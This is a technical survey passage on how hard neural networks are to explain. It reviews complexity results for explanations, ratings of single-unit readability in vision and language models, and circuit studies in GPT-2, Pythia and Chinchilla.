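Checking every possible input is easy with three binary features, which give eight inputs, but 100 features give about 10^30, so it matters whether an algorithm can find the answer without trying them all.

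### What counts as hard

An algorithm is efficient, in the sense these proofs use, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Four classes of harder problems matter here:

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems where an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a yes. One example is whether some change of at most k features reverses a decision, since anyone can make a proposed change and run the model.
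- coNP contains those where an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a no. One example is whether certain features settle a decision, since a single counterexample disproves it.
- Σ₂ (Sigma-2) contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any coNP question instantly, such as whether some set of at most k features settles a decision.
- #P contains the problems of counting solutions, such as counting completions.

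A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, that Σ₂-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems are harder than Σ₂-complete ones.

Barceló and colleagues use these classes to compare models. They call one kind of model strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question falls in some class for the first kind and is hard for a strictly larger class for the second. They compare free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons, and ReLU networks with a yes-or-no output. A free binary decision diagram is a generalised decision tree in which branches may rejoin but no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a linear model that outputs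 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

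The results in the table largely match the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. They don't show that either trees or linear models are easier to explain overall, because sufficient reasons are easier to compute for the perceptron, while counting is easier for the decision diagram.

Perceptrons are easy to explain because each feature contributes to the sum separately. The lender's rule is a perceptron that approves when 2 × income + savings + guarantor is at least 3. To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, an algorithm only has to flip features one at a time, starting with the one that moves the sum furthest towards the other side of the threshold, until the decision changes.

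In a ReLU network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. ReLU units can also compute logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) is NOT and max(0, x + y − 1) is AND. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and counting the inputs it accepts is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

### Hard cases and ordinary networks

Even one hidden layer can make it hard to find the smallest input change that flips a network's output. Suppose a town wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera at one or both ends of every street. A network can have one input per junction, equal to 1 if there is a camera and 0 otherwise, and one hidden unit per street, max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the inputs for the junctions at its ends. The unit is 1 if neither junction has a camera and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if every hidden unit is 0,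 and outputs 0 otherwise. Starting from no cameras, the smallest change that turns the output from 0 to 1 is to add the smallest set of cameras that covers every street. For three junctions with a street between each pair, that takes two cameras. Finding the smallest set for any town is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues also use in their proof.

This network encodes a puzzle, and a network trained on loan records may not resemble it. Like the hardness of counting linear regions, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how long the search takes for a typical trained network. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest looking for the properties that determine how difficult models are to interpret in practice.

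Hardness is also a property of a class of networks, not of any single network in it. For example, one network might output 1 when an odd number of its features are 1. Anyone who knows this rule can answer all the questions immediately, however many layers the network has. Flipping any one feature reverses the output, every feature must be known to determine the output, and exactly half of the completions give a 1 if at least one feature is free.

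An explanation that is easy to compute can still be hard for people to understand. Lipton's objection to linear models with very many inputs applies here too, because a computer can quickly find a perceptron's smallest sufficient reason, but nobody could take it in if it had 4,000 features. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well a formal measure matches what people already believe about models. They do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one, and they point out that most definitions refer to human judgement.

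An approximate answer may be good enough, and it is sometimes much easier to compute. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can estimate a perceptron's number of completions to within any chosen percentage of the true number. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for ReLU networks, because it would have to distinguish a formula with no solutions from a formula with one. But estimating roughly what share of applicants with a steady income the model approves requires less precision. Running the network on 10,000 random completions usually gives that share to within about one percentage point, at any depth.

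### Shallow networks against deep ones

The table has a single column for ReLU networks because every hardness result in it already holds for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, and adding layers does not move the problems into a higher complexity class. To compare networks of different depths, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which separates the size of a problem from another number that may be small, such as the number of features to change.

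For the town's map, an algorithm can decide whether k cameras are enough in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the map. For ten cameras, that is about a thousand times the size of the map, which is manageable even for a large town. Problems of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. Another problem, called the clique problem, is to find k junctions with a direct street between every two of them. But researchers believe that every algorithm for this problem has a running time in which the size of the map is raised to a power that grows with k.

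Parameterized complexity sorts problems beyond fixed-parameter tractability into levels. Barceló and colleagues use the levels W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which are based on circuits of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The standard problem at level t is to decide whether such a circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones. The circuit may have any fixed depth, but no path through it may include more than t gates with many inputs.

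Their theorem covers what they call restricted networks, in which the number of digits in each weight and bias grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of units. They count the output layer, so a network of six layers has five hidden ones. For every whole number t from 1 upwards, the theorem places the smallest-change problem for restricted networks with 3t + 3 layers:

- it is hard for W(Maj)[t];
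- it belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

If every level is strictly harder than the one below, then restricted networks with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more interpretable than those with 9t + 27 layers, with respect to the smallest change. For t = 1, this compares 6 layers with 36, and for t = 2, 9 with 45.

The two depths have to be so far apart because the theorem gives only a range of difficulty for each. With six layers, the problem is at least as hard as level 1 and no harder than level 10. With nine layers, the range is level 2 to level 13, so the two problems could be equally hard. The range stops overlapping with the six-layer range at 36 layers, where the problem is at least as hard as level 11.

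Extra layers raise the lower end of the range because a ReLU network can imitate a majority circuit layer by layer. Barceló and colleagues first rewrite any circuit of level t so that no path through it has more than 3t + 3 gates. Each path has at most t large gates from the original circuit, two gates for each of up to t + 1 groups of small gates, and a new output gate. A network with 3t + 3 layers can then reproduce the circuit, and finding an input with few ones becomes finding a small change from the all-zero input. A deeper network can reproduce circuits with more large gates in sequence, and so can encode problems from a higher level. To prove the upper end, they convert a network into a majority circuit with a few additional layers.

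This proves that depth makes one kind of explanation harder to compute, but it is little guide to how long the computation takes for real networks. Fellows and colleagues, who introduced the majority levels, showed that the lowest one is equivalent to the level of the clique problem, so the explanation is already hard to compute for networks with six layers. Trying every possible change also takes the same number of runs at any depth. With 100 features, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them. Each run takes about six times as long in a network of 36 layers as in a network of six, if the layers have the same width. The theorem concerns how much a cleverer algorithm could improve on trying every change in the worst case, as networks get wider and more features are allowed to change.

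Barceló and colleagues proved the separation only for the smallest change. It also depends on the unproved assumption that the levels are all different.

### Searching for circuits

Smallest changes and sufficient reasons explain a decision in terms of the input, not the network's internal workings. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the search for circuits. In interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out a given behaviour. In the simplest case, a set of units is a sufficient circuit for one input if the network gives the same output when every other unit is switched off.

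Testing a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run of the network, but a network of 64 units has about 1.8 × 10^19 subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. Removing units one at a time, until no single unit can be removed without changing the output, may leave a circuit that is larger than necessary. For example, two units may cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not.

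Finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains hard in networks with only four layers, so limiting depth alone does not make the problem tractable. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable when both depth and width are limited, or when the total number of units is. Either restriction limits the number of subsets to try, but a maximum of 64 units would still allow far too many for an exhaustive search.

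Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even with one hidden layer, but it becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the width alone is limited, however deep the network is. If the limit includes the input layer, this is because the network has a limited number of possible inputs. A network with ten Boolean features, for example, has only 1,024, and a computer can run it on all of them at any depth. However, few practical networks have so few features.

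Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for many circuit problems can guarantee a result within a fixed number of units of the best one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is achievable. Such a circuit is sufficient and contains at least one unit whose removal would make it insufficient. An algorithm can put the units in any order and consider switching them off one after another. The full network gives the right output, so if the network with every unit off does not, there must be a point where switching off one more unit breaks it. By repeatedly halving the range, the algorithm can find such a point among 1,000 units in about ten runs. The units still on just before that point form the circuit, but many of them may be unnecessary.

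These proofs allow for any setting of the weights. Researchers who look for circuits in language models study particular trained networks, where their heuristics may work well. But the hardness results rule out a general guarantee that such a heuristic has found the smallest circuit.

### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

A sufficient reason must hold for every way of filling in the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. If some pixels are a sufficient reason for reading an image as a 0, the model must still read it as a 0 when the other pixels show part of a cat. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that only have to hold for realistic inputs. They add a second model, a detector that classifies inputs as realistic or not, and ignore every input it rejects.

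This can make an explanation shorter. If every applicant has savings or a guarantor, a steady income alone guarantees approval, and the smallest sufficient reason drops from two features to one.

But finding the shorter explanation can be much harder. The main example from Amir and colleagues is a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. Without the detector, an efficient algorithm can find a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped. Recognising realistic images is harder than telling the two digits apart, so the detector may have to be a neural network, and finding the explanation then becomes NP-hard. They also proved that, for a broad family of explanations, the difficulty of explaining the detector largely determines the difficulty of explaining the classifier and detector together.

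The decision tree is equally simple in both cases, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from describing the data. A shallow classifier would also be harder to explain if the explanation had to account for a complicated distribution of inputs.

Amir and colleagues also showed that an efficient procedure can combine a classifier and a detector into one model of the same kind if both are neural networks or both are decision trees. Assuming that P ≠ NP (that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm), no efficient procedure can do this for linear classifiers. Linear models, which did well in the earlier table, therefore lose some of their advantage when explanations have to exclude unrealistic inputs.

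### Many small parts or a few large ones

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each decision. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared the effects of the models' size and number. Besides the questions in the table, they considered Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features.

All five problems remain hard even if every model in the ensemble has a fixed, small size, as long as the number of models can grow. This holds for trees, linear models and neural networks, so combining models by voting is enough to make the ensemble hard to explain.

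Explanations of a decision-tree ensemble are easier to compute when the number of trees is fixed. Efficient algorithms can then check a sufficient reason, find the smallest change, count completions and compute Shapley values. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree. The running time grows roughly like m^k for k trees with m leaves each, because an algorithm may have to check every combination of leaves. With 300 leaves in total, three trees of 100 leaves have a million combinations, while 150 trees of two leaves have about 10^45. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

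Checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change are easy for one linear model but hard for an ensemble of two. One model can test whether a selection of numbers adds up to at least a target, and the other whether it adds up to at most the target. Both vote yes only when the selection adds up to exactly the target, and finding such a selection is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. This hardness result depends on numbers with many digits, because a standard algorithm solves subset-sum quickly when the numbers are small. The proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂-hard uses five linear models.

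Combining neural networks into an ensemble does not move any of these problems into a higher complexity class, because an efficient procedure can merge the ensemble into a single network. The advice about trees does not carry over directly to networks, because tree depth and network depth are different things. But an ensemble of linear models that vote is itself a shallow network, with one hidden layer of units that output 0 or 1. Two such units are enough to make some explanations hard to compute, even without more layers.

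## Experiments that rate how understandable single units are as models grow

Worst-case proofs reveal little about whether people can understand the parts of an ordinary trained network. Researchers have tested this by rating how easily someone can tell what makes a single unit respond. Having understandable units is part of what Lipton calls decomposability. If depth makes networks opaque in this sense, units in deeper networks should tend to score worse.

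### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) that Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, conjectured that interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models become more capable.

The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because a person can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that don't quite fit the world. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah expected that around human-level performance, models would move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger thought these later concepts might be harder to understand only because people were trying to read them unaided.

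The conjecture concerns capability, not depth. Olah's example of interpretability rising with capability was that the image classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 is deeper, with 22 layers to AlexNet's eight, but has only about a ninth as many parameters.

In a comment on the post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah later played down the curve, saying he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. His informal evidence was that a digit classifier without a hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and large convolutional ones are perhaps slightly easier. He also suggested other causes for this pattern, such as overfitting or some peculiarity of vision models. In the same post, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the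 curve fits language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

### Matching units to concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. They used pictures in which people had marked where each concept appears. For each unit, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then divided the area these regions shared with a concept by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for that concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04.

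This threshold is lenient. If a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels, lamps cover 60 and the overlap is 10, the ratio is 10/150, or 0.07, which is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector. As a partial check, people looked at the images that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91 per cent of labels that other people had written.

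Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, added DenseNet-161, which came second.

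The order only roughly follows depth, since VGG-16 scored higher than the deeper GoogLeNet, and ResNet-152 scored higher than DenseNet-161. The count also favours wide layers, and the layer examined has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 but 256 in AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of detected concepts by the number of units, VGG-16 ranked first.

In a separate experiment, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the width of its last convolutional layer to 768 units. The network then detected many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, brought no significant increase, so width may not explain all of ResNet-152's lead. But ResNet-152 also has skip connections and other design differences, and neither paper compares deeper and shallower versions of a single architecture.

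Networks with the same architecture had different detectors depending on how they were trained. AlexNet had more detectors when trained to recognise scenes than when trained to recognise objects, perhaps because scenes contain many objects. Versions trained without human labels, for example to colour grey pictures, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent.

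Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with random mixtures of them. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's answers need not change, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent. The two versions compute the same function and have the same linear regions, so the number of regions can't determine how readable a network's units are.

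### Asking people to predict a unit's response

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could predict a unit's behaviour from example images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent.

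The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units from nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Thirty people judged each unit, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. Several of the comparisons help separate depth from other factors.

| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Depth | GoogLeNet (22 layers), ResNet-50 (50), DenseNet-201 (201) |
| Width | ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 |
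| Training data | ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B, each trained on 1 million or 400 million images |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading images | ResNet-50 with standard or robust training |

When the explanations were natural images, all nine models scored about 80 per cent, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. DenseNet-201 has four times as many layers as ResNet-50 but somewhat fewer parameters, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of depth, although they also connect their layers differently. This comparison does not support the idea that depth makes units much harder or much easier to understand.

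More data did not raise the average either. The two models trained on 400 million images did differ from the others in which layers were readable, with later layers scoring better than early ones. But these two models were also trained on a different task, matching pictures to captions, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

A score of 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme examples in the data set. For two of the models, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test with less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and were close to chance when the explanations were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but knew much less about how it responds to other images.

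### 835 models without human raters

Human ratings are too expensive for a broad survey, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the same task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and matches each new image to the set of examples it resembles more. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. They then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks from those that had not yet been tested on people. In the test that followed, 236 new participants did best on the units picked as easiest and worst on those picked as hardest.

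They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. These results confirm the finding from the nine models that scale brings no general improvement, and add evidence of a modest decline. Much of the difference between models came from a minority of units that were nearly impossible to interpret.

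GoogLeNet ranked first in Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's study but near the bottom in Network Dissection, which measured something different. Network Dissection counted the concepts a layer covers, and a layer with 2,048 units can cover more than one with 256 even if a smaller share of its units is readable. It also looked only at the last convolutional layer, whereas the other study averaged over nearly the whole network.

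The score depends on whether the images that activate a unit look alike, so a low score could mean that the unit represents either an alien concept or a confused one. The score may also be low for an ordinary concept whose examples look different, such as things people sit on. The decline after GoogLeNet could therefore be the last stretch of Olah's curve, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

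Within a network, readability started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tended to score higher, clearly for convolutional and linear layers and weakly for batch normalization. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore suggest that making layers wider, rather than adding more of them, might make a model more interpretable. Their evidence supports the point about width better than the point about number, because they measured position as a fraction of the whole network, which doesn't distinguish a network of 20 layers from one of 200.

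They also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The network's depth did not change during training, so depth cannot have caused the decline.

### Explaining neurons in language models

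In language models, researchers usually rate the neurons in the small network inside each layer. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the rating with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. GPT-4 received passages of text with one neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as a topic or kind of phrase. A second copy then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect match scores 1.

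They applied this to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 (about one neuron in 300) reached 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the model being explained grew.

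OpenAI suggests that the first trend may account for the second. That would be true if later layers are hard to explain because of the number of layers before them, since a deeper model would then have more hard layers and a lower average score. But if they are hard to explain because they are in the last third of the network, adding layers would leave the average unchanged. Larger language models are usually also wider, so the fall in scores with size does not show that depth was responsible. For example, GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers and hidden vectors of length 768, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and vectors of length 1,600.

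The trend across layers has some independent support. Atkinson and Feucht report that another automated method, tested on the language model BERT, also gave worse scores in later layers. In that test, the method explained combinations of activations instead of single neurons.

This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in vision models, where readability rises through most of the network. Part of the reason may be that Bills and colleagues described each neuron by the text it responds to, without considering its effect on what follows. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. Near the output, where a language model selects its next token, an explanation based only on the preceding text may leave out most of what a neuron does.

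The exact scores are also somewhat uncertain because an error in the activation function affected the recorded GPT-2 activations. OpenAI reported the error in August 2023 in a correction to the project's code page, which is copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms. A small numerical error is unlikely to have caused a steep fall in scores as models grew, but it could have changed individual scores.

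### When features share units

A low score may mean that the unit is the wrong thing to explain. Suppose a layer has four units and stores six features, only one of which is present at a time. Four units form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair, and the two units that are on identify the feature. But each unit belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated features. Researchers call it superposition when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

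Ratings of single units would make this layer seem hard to understand, even though it encodes features clearly. With six units, every feature could have its own unit, and the ratings would improve. This is why Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel expected wider layers to be easier to understand. A larger model may also represent more features, which would offset the gain. The argument depends on the number of features per unit in a layer, not on the number of layers.

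Bills and colleagues found direct evidence that some units are easier to explain than neurons. They searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search selected for high scores, so the directions are not a fair sample of what the layer represents. But both averages come from the same depth, and most of the difference between them came from the choice of unit.

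This is consistent with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, where mixing units made the network less readable, because random combinations of units can be less readable than single units even if carefully chosen ones are more so. Olah suspects that superposition matters more in language models, whose features tend to be sparser, meaning that each is present less often. In a first comparison on vision models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that sparse autoencoders, which search systematically for readable combinations, gave no consistent improvement over the original units.

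### Whether a good description is true

A plausible description of a unit can still be wrong about what the unit does in the network. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations by checking whether a neuron activates on all the text its explanation covers and on nothing else. They then changed the neuron's activation and looked for an effect on the output.

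Suppose the explanation is that a neuron represents years. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model answers 2001. Researchers can test the explanation by replacing the neuron's activation with its value when the text mentions 1990. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 1991. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. Some of these neurons may still contribute, because changing one hardly matters if many carry the year together. In that case, the single neuron would again be the wrong thing to describe.

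Scores also depend on who or what writes the explanation. In experiments by Bills and colleagues, scores rose slowly as the explainer model became stronger, and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations also raised scores. If scores fall when researchers use one explainer on larger and larger models, the neurons may have become harder to understand in general, or only too hard for that explainer. Training the explained models with different activation functions also improved scores, so architecture affects how understandable neurons are in language models as well.

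A more recent method, *NeuronScope* (2026), allows for a neuron having several meanings. It uses several cooperating AI agents to break a neuron's activity into simple conditions and group them by meaning, then explains each group separately. For example, one neuron might respond to words about causes in some texts and to prepositions in others. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a basic version of the method found about five groups per neuron. Some of the 2023 scores may therefore be low because each neuron was explained with only one short phrase.

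*NeuronScope* also covers Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but comparing its models can't show whether readability falls with depth, because they come from three developers and differ in training data and design. The larger models aren't always deeper, either. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Researchers still need to repeat the experiment in which Bills and colleagues found that readability fell steeply with size, using this kind of explainer and models that differ only in their number of layers.

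## Studies of circuits and features in small and large language models

Ratings of single units don't show how the units work together. Circuit studies start with something a model can do and look for the parts responsible. If larger or deeper models are harder to explain in this sense, their circuits should be harder to find or describe.

### How researchers find a circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains.

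GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Ablation, or switching a head off, is one way to test whether the head matters. Setting its output to zero is crude, because later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. This average preserves the grammar but removes the information that a name has occurred twice. An average over the original sentences would have kept that information, because they all repeat a name.

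Another method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one sentence, save a head's activation, and insert it into a run on another sentence. If the answer changes, the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. A head can affect the answer directly or by influencing a later head, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which inserts the saved activation only along chosen routes. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found.

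The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its main steps run in this order:

1. Some heads detect that John has occurred before and pass on the position of the first John.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) use this to steer later heads away from John.
3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Each step uses the result of the one before, so the circuit depends on depth. The separate steps also make the circuit easier to describe, because what each group of heads does can be explained in a sentence.

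Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions as well as the circuit. For example, they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra mention was of John.

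### What a circuit can leave out

The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when every other head is ablated. But a circuit can perform well without including everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads did the copying instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Ablating one part at a time would have made the name movers seem almost irrelevant.

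A complete circuit should respond to further ablations as the whole model does. Checking this for every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The circuit and the model behaved alike when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning.

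The circuit also omits the small networks in each layer (MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons), although ablating all of them after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. The explanation of this one behaviour in a 12-layer model is therefore detailed and useful, but incomplete. Comparisons with larger models can't assume that small models have been fully explained.

### The same tasks in models of different sizes

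The Pythia models are well suited to such a comparison because the research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same data. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a year later than the first.

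Patching every connection separately takes more runs as a model grows. Tigges and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, so the number of runs did not depend on the model's size. They kept the highest-scoring connections, adding more until the circuit reached at least 80 per cent of the whole model's performance.

On the indirect-object task, the Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use broadly the same steps as GPT-2 small. The smallest model tested, which is below this range, never learned the task. Tigges and colleagues found that more than 50 per cent of each step generally depended on the expected type of head, and more than 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. The differences were small: the 160-million-parameter model has no heads that directly detect repeated words, while the larger ones do, and some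 heads that lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small lower the score of the wrong one in Pythia.

The circuits contained more parts in larger models. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. But these correlations don't show how fast the circuits grew, and larger models have more heads overall. The 160-million-parameter Pythia has 144 heads and the 1.4-billion-parameter one has 384, so a circuit that used the same share of heads in both models would have 2.7 times as many in the larger one.

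The list of parts can grow or change while a short description of the rule they carry out stays the same, as with linear regions. The parts also changed during training while the method stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Larger models tended to keep the same parts for longer.

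This is good evidence that a method found in a small model can carry over to one many times larger. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. Their study also cannot separate the effects of depth and width, because the Pythia models differ in both.

### A circuit in an 80-layer model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose multiple-choice questions, a task that small models cannot do. They studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. It chose the right letter for 68 per cent of questions in a standard test, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. The researchers investigated how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the letter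 beside it, not how it identifies the right answer.

The residual stream makes part of this search easy at any depth. The final vector is the sum of what every head and MLP has added, so if its overall scale is held fixed, a single run is enough to measure how much each part contributes directly to each letter's score. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of all 45 together with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

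Finding the important parts worked about as well as in small models, but explaining what they do was harder. Some attention heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. These "correct letter" heads rely on information from earlier heads, most clearly one in layer 24 that attends to the text of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct letter heads represent a letter by its place in the list (first, second and so on). The researchers compressed the signals these heads use to choose a letter to three dimensions without losing performance, which suggested a simple code.

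They then replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The three-dimensional code now recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did poorly. The heads therefore seem to use both an answer's place in the list and the familiar letters. A short description such as "find the number of the right answer and copy its label" is only approximately correct.

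Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct contribution had a much smaller effect when they patched them and let the rest of the model respond. They also found that some heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. The work was very labour-intensive and covered mainly the last part of the circuit.

We can't tell whether Chinchilla's size is the reason the explanation is only partial, because the smaller versions cannot do the task and so give no comparison. The two studies also used different standards. Wang and colleagues mostly explained the heads on one narrow kind of sentence, while Lieberum and colleagues changed the labels to see whether their explanation still held. A similar test might have exposed gaps in the explanation of Wang and colleagues' smaller model too.

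### Attribution graphs

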